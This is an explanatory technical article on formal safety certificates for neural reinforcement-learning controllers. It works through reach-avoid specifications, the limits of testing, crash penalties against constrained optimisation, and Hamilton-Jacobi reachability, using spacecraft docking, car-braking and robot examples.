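# Formal Safety Certificates for Neural Reinforcement Learning Policies

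## A neural policy and the system it controls

A formal safety certificate is a mathematical function that proves that a controlled machine will never enter a condition its designers have ruled out, that it will reach a state they want, or both. Here the controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, a process of trial and error guided by a numerical score instead of instructions. The subject draws on control theory, where such proofs go back to Aleksandr Lyapunov's 1892 work on stable motion, and on formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

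Such networks now control real hardware. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes the first one to control a satellite's attitude, the direction it points, in orbit. It flew on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025, where monitoring software could switch the network off if the telemetry left preset limits. AFRL (2026), the research laboratory of the US Air Force, has since announced a flight in which a network steered a small satellite to its objective within a single orbit and without human help. Its engineers had prepared the network with simulations and laboratory tests. Both precautions are sensible, but neither establishes in advance that the network will never give a bad command.

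### States, actions and the closed loop

The state of a system is a list of numbers that describes it at one moment, completely enough that knowing more about its past would not help predict what comes next. One example is the docking problem in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024), in which a small spacecraft, the deputy, has to fly up to another, the chief. The deputy moves in a plane, so its state has four numbers: its position along two axes, measured from the chief, and its velocity along each. The state has to include velocity because a craft 5 m away and drifting toward the chief has a different future from one at the same position drifting away from it.

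An action is whatever the controller can choose at each step. The deputy's controller chooses two thrust forces, one per axis, each between −1 and +1 newton, on a craft of 12 kg. The dynamics are the rule by which the present state and the chosen action produce the next state. Writing x(t) for the state at step t and u(t) for the action:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

For the deputy, f comes from the Clohessy–Wiltshire equations, a standard linear approximation to the motion of one orbiting body relative to another. The dynamics can also be random. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) gives f a random disturbance with a known distribution as a third input, because a model built from data only approximates the real system.

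A policy π is a rule that maps the current state to an action, u(t) = π(x(t)). A neural network policy takes the state as a list of numbers and computes the action through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. These networks can be tiny by modern AI standards. Mandal and colleagues settled on two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The InnoCube network takes in 39 numbers once a second and returns three torques, one for each of the satellite's reaction wheels. Speeding up a wheel in one direction turns the satellite in the other. The 39 inputs include two consecutive sets of readings and the last wheel command, so that the network can infer from the change how the satellite is responding.

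Put the policy into the dynamics and the free choice of action disappears:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t)))

The system together with the policy that controls it is called the closed loop. Apart from chance, each state in the closed loop determines the next, and the sequence of states from a given start is a trajectory. Safety is a property of the closed loop, not of the network alone. The same weights on a craft of twice the mass make a different closed loop, and a proof about the first would not apply to the second.

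### How the network learns

*Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) describes the method's central idea as specifying the agent's goal and leaving open how it should behave. The formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. The reward function returns a number after every step. For instance, the docking reward of Mandal and colleagues combines terms for distance closed, thrust used, breaches of the safety limit, and final success or failure.

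The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, with later ones counting for less:

G = r(0) + γ·r(1) + γ²·r(2) + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps about 37% of its weight. Because the dynamics, and sometimes the policy, involve chance, training is meant to increase the expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes. For a policy π, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value function V(s) as the expected return when the system starts in state s and follows π from then on.

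Training consists of many attempts, usually in simulation. The algorithm runs the current policy, records which actions led to higher returns, and shifts the network's weights so that those actions become more likely. Djebko and colleagues trained their network entirely on simulated satellites, and varied the moments of inertia by up to 15% per axis so that the network would not depend on one exact model. During training, a policy often picks its actions partly at random, to explore. Work on certificates mostly deals with deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in a given state.

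### Four sets and one promise

The designer also has to specify which states are dangerous, by naming sets of states, because these definitions don't include that information.

The initial set contains the states from which the system may start. In the largest docking task that Mandal and colleagues certified, the deputy starts at rest anywhere in a square that extends 11 m from the chief in each direction. The unsafe set contains the states that the system must never enter. For the deputy these are all positions more than 12 m out along either axis, and all states, wherever they lie, that break a speed limit:

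speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance from the chief

Speeds are in metres per second, distances are in metres, and n = 0.001027 radians per second is the rate at which the chief circles the Earth. The speed limit is 0.2 m/s right beside the chief and about 0.22 m/s at a distance of 10 m. A deputy that started from rest and held full thrust along one axis would exceed the limit in under three seconds. Safety depends on speed as well as position, so the same position can be safe at 0.1 m/s and unsafe at 0.3 m/s. The safe set contains the states that the designer allows, which here are all states outside the unsafe set. The target set, which the system must eventually reach, is a square with sides of 0.7 m around the chief.

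With these sets in hand, the promise that engineers want from the closed loop has the following form:

> Every trajectory that starts in the initial set reaches the target set at some time step, and lies outside the unsafe set at every time step up to then.

This is a reach-avoid specification. Mandal and colleagues define a stricter version, which forbids the unsafe set at all times, including after arrival. The difference hardly matters for docking, where arrival ends the manoeuvre, but it matters a good deal for a satellite that has to hold its direction for hours.

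When the dynamics are stochastic, Žikelić and colleagues require the same outcome with probability at least p, still for every state in the initial set. The probability is taken over the disturbances only. A policy that succeeds from 99% of the starting states therefore does not satisfy the specification with p = 0.99 if its probability of success from the rest is zero.

### An example to work by hand

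A system with a single number as its state is enough to see the promise kept. Let the dynamics be x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), and let the policy be u = −0.2x, a plain formula in place of a network. The closed loop is then

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.2x(t) = 0.8x(t)

so the state shrinks to four fifths of its size at each step. The system starts with |x| at most 1. The unsafe set is |x| at least 3, and the target set is |x| at most 0.1.

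After t steps, the distance from zero is 0.8ᵗ times its starting value. It never grows, so it never exceeds 1, let alone 3. Trajectories starting at x = 1 and x = −1 take the longest to reach the target, and their distance from zero is 0.107 after ten steps and 0.086 after eleven. Every trajectory therefore reaches the target within eleven steps and never enters the unsafe set. This short argument covers infinitely many starting states and an unlimited number of steps.

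It works because the closed loop has a simple formula for the state at any future time, which a closed loop containing a neural network generally lacks. One alternative is to write out a copy of the network for each time step and have a program check the whole chain at once. But the trained docking networks of Mandal and colleagues took at least 50 steps on average to dock, and the team judged that even the best checking programs would be unlikely to be able to check a chain that long.

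### What testing can establish

The obvious way to test the system is to run it many times and look for failures. If 1,000 runs from random starting states show no failure, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because at that rate the chance of 1,000 clean runs would be 0.997 to the power 1,000, or just under 5%. In general, n clean runs give an upper bound of roughly 3/n at the same confidence level, so claiming less than one failure in a million runs requires about three million clean runs.

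Testing gives real information, but only about an average over the starting states the tester drew from. For example, the policy in the one-number system could have a flaw that makes it output +3 instead of about −0.1 between x = 0.5 and x = 0.50001. Any trajectory that lands in that interval jumps to about 3.5, inside the unsafe set. About one start in 35,000 leads to this failure, either because it lies in the interval or because its trajectory enters the interval on the way down. A batch of 1,000 runs with uniformly random starts would have no failures about 97% of the time. The tester would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3%, even though the system would fail every time it started at 0.500005.

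Tests of actual docking policies are also useful for comparing controllers, but they do not identify the states from which a controller will fail. Mandal and colleagues ran several trained networks on 4,000 random trajectories each. A network with two layers of 64 neurons scored 100% on both safety and docking, while a larger one, with two layers of 200, stayed safe in only 92% of its runs. Even if the perfect score means there were no failures, it bounds the failure rate at about 0.075%, and only for starts like those in the test, at rest and within 10 m of the chief along each axis. It does not cover a deputy that starts with some sideways drift. Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026), in *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, report that their policy achieved capture in 78.7% of episodes and broke operational limits at a third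 of the rate of a conventional controller, which captured every time.

Testing is also limited because every run has to end. A run that enters the unsafe set disproves the promise of safety, but a run that stays safe for 2,000 steps does not show that step 2,001 will be safe. For arrival, a finite run can show success but not failure. The smallest docking network that Mandal and colleagues tried, with two layers of four neurons, docked in only 10% of its runs before the cut-off at 2,000 steps, but the other 90% might have docked later. One advantage of testing over proof is that engineers can test the machine itself. A proof concerns the equation f, so it applies to the machine only as far as f is accurate.

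A certificate is meant to reach the same conclusion as the hand calculation without needing its formula. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) defines a certificate as a function that satisfies certain conditions, chosen so that if such a function exists, the specification holds. Like the value function, it assigns one number to each state. Roughly, the number must be low where the system starts, be high in unsafe states, and fall as the closed loop runs. *Neural Control with Certificates for Safe Autonomy* (Zikelic, 2025) calls a certificate "a locally checkable witness of correctness". It is locally checkable because each condition concerns a single state, or a state and what can follow it one step later, so nobody has to trace a trajectory to its end. Checking is still hard because the conditions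 must hold at every relevant state, and a continuous system has infinitely many. The function can come from anywhere, including a second neural network trained for the purpose. Nobody needs to trust that network's training, because a rigorous check will reject a bad candidate.

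## Why maximising reward does not secure safety

Instead of doing the work of finding and checking a certificate, a designer can build safety into the reward. The reward function subtracts a large penalty whenever the system enters the unsafe set, so policies that enter it score worse and training moves away from them. This often helps, but it does not guarantee safety, because training maximises average reward and a policy with a high average can still cause a rare disaster. The designer also usually doesn't know enough about the system to tell how large the penalty must be.

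### The price of a crash

Suppose that a robot earns 10 for reaching a goal and pays 1 for every step. It can take a 3-step route, on which it crashes 5% of the time, or an 8-step route, on which it never crashes. A crash comes at the last step, so the robot has already paid for all three steps, loses the 10 and also pays a penalty C. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

- short route: 0.95 × 10 − 3 − 0.05C = 6.5 − 0.05C
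- long route: 10 − 8 = 2

The short route has the higher expected return whenever the crash penalty C is below 90. If C is 50, five times the value of the goal, a flawless learning algorithm would produce a robot that takes the short route and crashes on one trip in 20.

If the risk is 1% instead of 5%, the break-even penalty rises to 490. For a risk q it is 5/q − 10, so a risk of 0.1% needs a penalty above 4,990. Rarer crashes need larger penalties, and their frequency is harder to estimate. A designer who believed the risk was 5% and chose a penalty of 200, more than twice the break-even value, would still get a policy that takes the short route if the true risk were 1%.

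A finite crash penalty is reasonable for damage that can be traded against reward, such as wear on a gripper. If a penalty of 200 accurately reflects the harm, a 1% risk is worth taking. But a reach-avoid specification forbids entering the unsafe set, and for any finite penalty C, maximising reward can still favour a route that risks entering it if the risk is small enough.

The expected return is also an average over starting states. The flawed one-number policy described earlier failed from about one starting state in 35,000. A penalty of 1,000 for that failure would lower the expected return by less than 0.03. The failure would seldom occur during training, and fixing it would barely raise the expected return.

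Published reward functions for autonomous driving can score a crash above staying parked. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) examined ten of them in detail. Nine allowed a comparison between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway and a car that stays parked, and seven of those gave the crash the higher return. For the other two, the paper calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. Even under the stricter of these, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as the paper's estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would score at least as well as a parked car. All ten reward functions came from research projects rather than products, and one was for a racing game. Still, all eight research groups that told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards had tuned them by trial and error until the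 learned driving looked satisfactory.

### Penalties that stop the machine

Setting the penalty C at a million would work in the example because the long route carries no risk, but it can fail when every route carries some risk. Suppose the long route has a risk of 0.1%, and the robot can also stay where it is for a return of 0. The long route's expected return is then 1.99 − 0.001C, which makes it the best choice for penalties between about 92 and 1,990. Above that, the robot does best by staying where it is. This keeps it safe but breaks the other half of the specification, because it never reaches the target set.

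Training can produce an unsafe or useless policy even when a safe and useful one exists. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a circle wider than the area it was allowed to use. With a penalty coefficient of 1 for leaving that area, the robot ran outside it and accumulated violations, while with a coefficient of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

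Knox and colleagues suggest addressing this objection to heavy collision penalties by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This may help the algorithm get past the stage at which every attempt ends in a crash, but it does not determine what the true value is.

### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that, under certain conditions, penalising failure is enough to make optimal policies safe. Above some finite penalty, every optimal policy avoids failure from every state where failure can still be avoided, and it also earns as much reward as any safe policy could. The designer therefore only has to set the penalty high enough.

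The proof needs deterministic dynamics and a bound on how long failure can be put off. Call a state doomed if every policy eventually fails from it, and suppose that failure from a doomed state always comes within T steps. Then the best achievable return from such a state is at most

R × (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − p × γᵀ

where R is the highest reward available per step in doomed states and p is the penalty. The left-hand term is fixed, while the right-hand term grows with p. A large enough p therefore makes entering any doomed state worse than staying among the states from which safety is possible, and an optimal policy never crosses over. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches a similar threshold by a similar argument, with a cost that the system goes on paying at every step after it fails.

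Because of the factor γᵀ, the required penalty grows with the time failure can take to arrive. If that is 100 steps, discounting multiplies the penalty by about 2.7 at γ = 0.99 and by about 38,000 at γ = 0.9. With a low γ, a distant crash has little effect on the learner's objective, even one that is already unavoidable.

The penalty needed for safety also depends on the task reward. Massiani and colleagues computed how large the penalty must be to keep a simplified satellite from crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the only reward was 1 for resting at the desired point, any penalty above zero was enough. When the satellite earned 1 for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the threshold was 111. A reward that discouraged high speed and thrust raised it to 136. They could compute these thresholds because the model had only two state variables and a computer could work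 out the value of every point on a grid. They note that the minimum penalty is often impossible to compute for larger systems.

In the example of the robot and its two routes, the break-even penalty grew without limit as the risk shrank because crashes were a matter of chance. In a deterministic system, by contrast, a given route from a given start either crashes or does not. Putting q = 1 into 5/q − 10 gives a break-even penalty of −5, so a route certain to crash loses even with no penalty. The team expects its result to carry over to systems with disturbances, provided that some states remain safe whatever the disturbance does. If there are no such states, it expects penalties to harm performance, as they did when both of the robot's routes carried some risk.

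Even in the deterministic case, the theorem covers only exactly optimal policies. A neural network only approximates one, and it uses the same weights for safe and doomed states, so adjusting its output in one region can disturb it in the other. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety for networks. *ROSARL* (2023) offers a practical alternative to guessing the penalty, an algorithm that estimates it during training from its own predictions of return. The accompanying proof shows that the penalty minimises the probability of reaching an unsafe state, but that minimum may be above zero.

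### Limits on expected cost

The other main approach keeps danger out of the reward altogether. A constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book, adds a cost function c and a limit d to the ordinary decision process. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that satisfy

E[c(0) + γ·c(1) + γ²·c(2) + …] ≤ d

The designer no longer has to guess how heavily to weigh crashes against goals. If the robot's cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, again without discounting, then d is the highest crash rate allowed. The designer can set it without knowing how risky each route is.

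A limit of this kind still permits some crashes. At d = 0.05 the robot may take the short route every time. At d = 0.01 the best policy is to choose at random, taking the short route on one trip in five. Its crash rate is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, exactly at the limit. Its expected return, now without a crash penalty, is 0.2 × 6.5 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.9, compared with 2 if it never took the short route. This policy is the correct solution to the problem as posed, even though the robot crashes once in a hundred trips.

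No fixed penalty reliably reproduces that policy. The robot always takes the short route if the penalty is below 90 and always takes the long route if it is above 90. At exactly 90 the two routes are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal, including always taking the short route. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example and conclude that penalties suit problems where no risk is permitted better than problems where a little is. *Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally, and gives a case where the objective and the constraint trade off along a quarter circle. A penalty coefficient below 1 leads to a solution that ignores the constraint, a coefficient above 1 leads to one that sacrifices the objective, and no coefficient produces the compromise that the constraint specifies.

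Common cost budgets are generous. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) uses a budget of 25 per episode, the convention for Safety Gym, a standard benchmark of simulated robots among hazards. *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, calls a policy safe when its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25 per episode. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy that takes 96 unsafe steps in a quarter of its episodes and none in the rest has an average cost of 24 and counts as safe.

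In theory, setting d to zero closes the loophole. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if violations have probability zero. But the algorithm has to estimate that average from a finite number of runs, and, as in testing, runs without violations do not rule out a small failure rate.

Lagrangian methods, the most common family of algorithms for these problems, turn the penalty into a variable. The policy maximises reward minus ν times cost, and after each round of training the algorithm updates the multiplier ν:

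ν ← max(0, ν + α × (measured cost − d))

Here α is a step size. The penalty multiplier rises while the policy is over its limit and falls while it is under. The multiplier always lags behind the policy, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against mistaking the method for a hard safety filter. Achiam and colleagues saw this lag in their four-legged robot. Its costs stayed roughly within the limit until it learned to run, around the 350th round, and then rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

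The team's own algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization or CPO, works out its trade-off afresh at every update. It looks for the largest estimated gain in reward among policies that stay close to the current one and whose estimated cost is within the limit. If the algorithm solved each of these problems exactly, the expected cost of the new policy would be at most

d + √(2δ) × γ × ε / (1 − γ)²

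where δ limits how far the policy may move in one update, and ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action shifts expected future cost. This is a real theorem about a neural policy, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) credits the algorithm with keeping training safe. The numbers are less comforting. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 the added term is about 1,400 × ε, so an ε of only 0.01 lets the cost exceed its limit by 14, on a scale where a system that was unsafe at every step would score 100.

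In practice CPO does better than its bound, though not consistently. Achiam and colleagues found that it kept the cost close to the limit on all their tasks. *SteinGate* (2026), which compares CPO with a newer method, reports that CPO's costs stayed near or above the limit throughout training, while those of Lagrangian methods stayed above it. Small limits are especially difficult. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), a CPO agent with a limit of 0.01 learned nothing about its task and settled on not moving. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that both CPO and Lagrangian methods struggle with small limits. The paper therefore raises the limit to 0.5, but in four of six fairly simple environments neither algorithm converged within a million steps.

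Žikelić and colleagues object mainly that these methods satisfy their constraints only in expectation, which makes them less suitable where a single violation can be catastrophic.

### How trained policies behave

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) tested penalties and constrained methods on two tasks whose reference paths deliberately leave the safe set, so that good tracking conflicts with safety. In one, a simulated wheeled vehicle follows a winding path for 20 seconds. The path swings 2.5 m to either side, but the lane extends only 1.8 m each way. In the other, a quadrotor flies a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling it must not cross. They trained each method ten times from different random seeds and ran each resulting network for 1,000 episodes.

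The two penalty baselines subtracted 1 and 1,000 respectively from the reward for each step outside the safe set. The Lagrangian method and CPO assigned each such step a cost of 1, with a cost limit of zero. An episode counts as safe only if every step is inside the safe set. The errors below are root-mean-square distances from the reference, averaged over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: lateral error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
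|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |

The vehicle's reward function explains the first row. When the path is at its widest, a vehicle that stops at the edge of the lane loses about 7.6 in tracking reward at that step, while one that follows the path out of the lane loses 1. Leaving the lane therefore earns more reward, just as taking the short route did for the robot.

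With a penalty of 1,000, staying in the lane earns more reward than following the path outside it. The result fits the theorem of Massiani and colleagues well, because the dynamics are deterministic and a large enough penalty kept the vehicle in its lane every time. On the quadrotor, the same penalty failed in roughly ten episodes out of 10,000, and the worst breach of the ceiling was 4 mm. The vehicle stayed safe but tracked the path less closely than it could have. Its lateral error in the table is 1.11 m, while a perfect driver who followed the path and kept to the lane's edge wherever the path went outside would have an error of about 0.35 m. But Yun and colleagues tried only two penalties, a factor of 1,000 apart. A value in between might have given safe driving and closer tracking, so the experiment does not show that penalties force a choice between the two.

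The CPO results call for even more caution. The car strayed as far as 77 m from the lane, and the quadrotor's position error averaged over 10 m on a loop of 1.5 m radius. These networks seem never to have learned to drive or fly, which is a different failure from trading safety for reward. On the quadrotor, the penalty baselines also started from a network that could already fly the loop, and the paper does not say that CPO or the Lagrangian method did.

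A particular CPO vehicle does not necessarily have a 64.2% chance of being safe on its next trip. On both tasks, the low penalty, the Lagrangian method and CPO each produced at least one network out of ten that had no safe episodes, while others did much better. Training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce either a safe policy or a useless one.

Because the reference paths are unsafe by design, the shares are a poor guide to how often such policies would fail in ordinary use. They do show whether a method keeps to a rule when breaking it earns more reward, which is the case that matters for a guarantee. Results on other tasks suggest that unsafe reference paths are not the only cause of the violations. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports the share of safe episodes on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Several of these tasks ask a robot to reach a goal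 or push an object among hazards. A Lagrangian method was safe in 45% to 86% of episodes, depending on the task. CPO was safe in 77% to 100%, but its score for reward earned safely was negative on five of the seven tasks, so much of that safety came from doing the task badly.

Newer algorithms have narrowed the gap. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) presents an algorithm that violated the constraint in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two of four Safety Gymnasium tasks, with returns close to those of the best competing method. On a third task, with a simulated racing car, it kept violations below those of two rival methods but earned less reward. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their agent had no violations on Safety Gym and earned about 95% of the reward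 of leading methods. The agent relied on a separate safeguard to keep it safe.

Yun and colleagues' method, which corrects unsafe actions while the policy runs, was also safe in every episode on both tasks. On the vehicle task, this matches the safety record of the crude penalty of 1,000. But the evidence that the penalty-trained networks are safe covers only the episodes tested, whereas the corrected policy is proved safe, under stated assumptions, from every starting state in a specified set.

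## Safe sets, target sets and the states from which both can be met

A proof of safety covers a particular set of starting states, which is usually smaller than the safe set. Some states are safe, but the controller cannot avoid eventually reaching an unsafe state from them, so a designer has to work out which safe states allow the system to stay safe.

### A car approaching a wall

Suppose a car is heading straight for a wall and cannot steer. Its state is its distance d from the wall in metres and its speed v in metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The safe set is d ≥ 0, so stopping with the bumper touching the wall counts as safe. One inequality defines this safe set, but whether anyone could write down a safe set for more complex harms is part of the debate over guaranteed safe AI.

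Stopping from speed v takes at least v²/10 metres, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. A car 30 m from the wall at that speed is still in the safe set, but even under full braking it hits the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s. Its state is doomed in the sense used earlier for penalties.

A set is invariant if the closed loop never leaves it after entering, so whether a set is invariant depends on the policy. If the policy always brakes at 2 m/s² until the car stops, the car needs v²/4 metres to stop, and the set d ≥ v²/4 is invariant. If the policy holds the speed constant, the same set is not invariant, because every moving car eventually reaches the wall. An invariant set proves a policy safe if it contains the initial set and lies inside the safe set. The second condition is needed because the set of all states, including crashes, is invariant under any policy.

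In a control-invariant set, every state has some available action that keeps the system inside. The set d ≥ v²/6 is an example, because a car that brakes at 3 m/s² or harder never leaves it. This property depends only on the car and its brakes, so it does not show that a particular network is safe, since the network might accelerate.

The union of two control-invariant sets is also control-invariant, because an action that keeps the system in one of them keeps it in the union. The union of all the control-invariant sets inside the safe set is therefore the largest one, called the viability kernel. It contains exactly the states from which some policy can keep the system safe forever.

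| Set | Condition for the car | Distance needed at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Safe set | d ≥ 0 | 0 m |
| Invariant set under braking at 2 m/s² | d ≥ v²/4 | 100 m |
| A control-invariant set | d ≥ v²/6 | 67 m |
| Viability kernel | d ≥ v²/10 | 40 m |

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) uses "safe set" for the viability kernel, while Yun and colleagues use it for the states the designer allows. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) distinguishes a car's safety at one instant from its safety over the whole time it needs to avoid a hazard.

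Proving safety on a set much smaller than the kernel reduces performance. A policy confined to d ≥ v²/4 has to start slowing down 100 m from the wall, when 40 m would be enough. By contrast, Yun and colleagues used a backup policy to build a control-invariant set for their lane-keeping vehicle that covered 98.18% of the kernel on a slice of the state space at 5 m/s.

Invariant sets are hard to find for complicated dynamics. Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, therefore prove only that a neural controller stays safe for its first K steps. On five driving and drone tasks, they trained controllers whose proofs covered up to ten times as many steps as those of earlier methods. Such a proof is useful for a task that ends within K steps, but it can also hold for a state from which a later safety violation is unavoidable.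 The car at 30 m and 20 m/s, for example, cannot avoid a violation but is provably safe for the next 1.9 seconds.

### Reaching, staying and converging

The reach-avoid set contains the states from which some policy brings the system to the target set without first entering the unsafe set. Hsu and colleagues point out that computing it by intersecting the viability kernel with the set of states from which the target is reachable can wrongly include some states and omit others.

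Suppose the target is a parking bay behind the wall, and the equations of motion let the car pass through the wall. From 50 m at 20 m/s, one policy reaches the bay and another avoids the wall, but no policy does both, so the state is not in the reach-avoid set. Now let the target be the strip of road between 25 m and 20 m from the wall. A car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s enters the strip about a quarter of a second later, before any crash, so its state is in the reach-avoid set. But the state is outside the viability kernel, because the car cannot avoid hitting the wall afterwards.

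If the car has to survive after it arrives, the specification must require more than reaching the target. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reaching a set by a deadline from being in it at the deadline. With a deadline of one second, the car reaches the strip in time but cannot be in it at the deadline. Even under full braking, it leaves the strip after 0.54 seconds and is 12.5 m from the wall at one second.

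To stay in a target, the system has to reach a control-invariant set inside it. A car 30 m from the wall has 10 m to stop before the far edge of the strip, so it can stay in the strip only if its speed is at most 10 m/s. At any higher speed, it can reach the strip but can't stop before leaving it.

Convergence means that the state gets ever closer to a single point. The one-number system from earlier converges to zero. A trajectory starting at x = 1 enters the target interval around zero and stays there, but it never equals zero exactly, so it would never reach a target consisting of zero alone. A system can also stay in its target set without converging, as a satellite does when it swings back and forth within its pointing tolerance.

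### A value for the worst moment

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes these sets by giving every state a value. It starts from a margin function, which is negative in unsafe states and at least zero elsewhere. For the car, the margin can simply be d. The value of a state is the worst margin that the system will meet under the best possible policy:

V(x) = max over policies of [ min over times t of margin(x(t)) ]

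For the car, V is d − v²/10, the distance from the wall at which it stops under full braking. At 20 m/s, V is 10 m if the car starts 50 m from the wall and −10 m if it starts 30 m away, where it would need another 10 m of road to stop. The viability kernel is the set of states where V is at least zero.

Because the value uses the minimum margin along a trajectory, large margins at other times can't offset a violation, as they can in a sum of rewards. A trajectory with margins 5, 5, 5 and −1 has a total of 14, while one with margins 1, 1, 1 and 1 has a total of 4. Their minimum margins are −1 and 1, so the value ranks the safe trajectory higher without the designer having to tune a crash penalty.

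The value also has a step-by-step form, which *CrossSafe* (2026) gives as

V(x) = min{ margin(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

The worst moment is either now or later, and if it is later, the best action makes it least severe. If an unknown disturbance also acts on the system, the calculation becomes a game. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes the controller as acting to keep the system safe while the disturbance pushes it as hard as possible out of the safe set. In continuous time, this recursive calculation becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton-Jacobi equation.

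The classical solution method lays a grid over the states, sets V equal to the margin at every grid point, and applies the recursion repeatedly. Each round extends the horizon by one step. For the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, the value is 12.5 m over a one-second horizon, 0 over two seconds, −7.5 m over three, and −10 m over four or more.

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, the four-variable docking problem needs 100 million points, and the ten-variable quadrotor in the earlier experiments would need 10²⁰. Hsu and colleagues (2021) put the practical limit at about five variables, and *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) puts it at six.

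Some larger problems have a structure that lets them be solved with fewer variables. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, study two aircraft whose positions and headings make up six variables. Only the relative position and heading matter for a collision, so they solved the problem in three variables on a grid of about 530,000 points. A six-variable grid of the same resolution would have had about 280 billion points.

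### Learning the reach-avoid value

Reinforcement learning offers a way around the grid, because it updates values at the states the system visits. Hsu and colleagues adapted it to reach-avoid problems. They reverse the sign, so that a negative value means success. Let l(x) be negative inside the target set and positive outside it, and let g(x) be positive in the unsafe set and negative elsewhere. The value then satisfies

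V(x) = max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u of V(f(x, u)) } }

The inner minimum is negative if the system is at the target now or can still reach it safely later. The outer maximum is positive if the current state is unsafe, whatever the value of the inner minimum.

However, this equation can have several solutions. For example, if a state has g = −1 and l = 2 and every action leaves the system there, the system never reaches the target, so the correct value is 2. But the equation reduces to V = max{−1, min{2, V}}, which every number from −1 to 2 satisfies, including negative ones that would wrongly indicate success.

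Hsu and colleagues remove the ambiguity with a discount factor γ below 1. Their discounted reach-avoid Bellman backup, the rule that updates the value of each state, is

V(x) ← γ · max{ g(x), min{ l(x), min over u of V(f(x, u)) } } + (1 − γ) · max{ l(x), g(x) }

One can read γ as the probability that the run continues, and the last term as the score if it stops now. In the example, the only solution is now V = 2. More generally, the backup is a contraction, meaning that applying it to any two candidate value functions reduces the largest gap between them to at most γ times its previous size. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same function from any starting point.

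Discounting can exclude states from which the target can be reached safely. Suppose that l is 1 outside the target and −1 inside it, that g is −1 everywhere, and that the target is n steps away. The discounted value is then 1 − 2γⁿ, which is negative, indicating success, only if γⁿ is above one half. This holds up to 6 steps from the target with γ = 0.9 and up to 68 steps with γ = 0.99. Hsu and colleagues prove that the discounted reach-avoid set always lies inside the true one and, under mild conditions, approaches it as γ approaches 1. Starting with a γ as high as 0.99 made training extremely slow, so in several experiments they raised γ gradually.

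Their convergence proof covers tabular Q-learning, which stores a number for each state-action pair and updates it after each observed transition. If the states and actions come from finite grids, exploration never stops, and the learning rates shrink suitably, the table converges with probability 1 to the correct discounted values for the gridded system. But this system only approximates the continuous one, and the table grows exponentially with dimension, as the classical grid does.

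Hsu and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network to handle larger problems, but the proof does not cover the network. The contraction argument assumes that each state's value can change independently, which a network's shared weights prevent. The theorem about caution does not cover the network either, because it concerns the exact solution.

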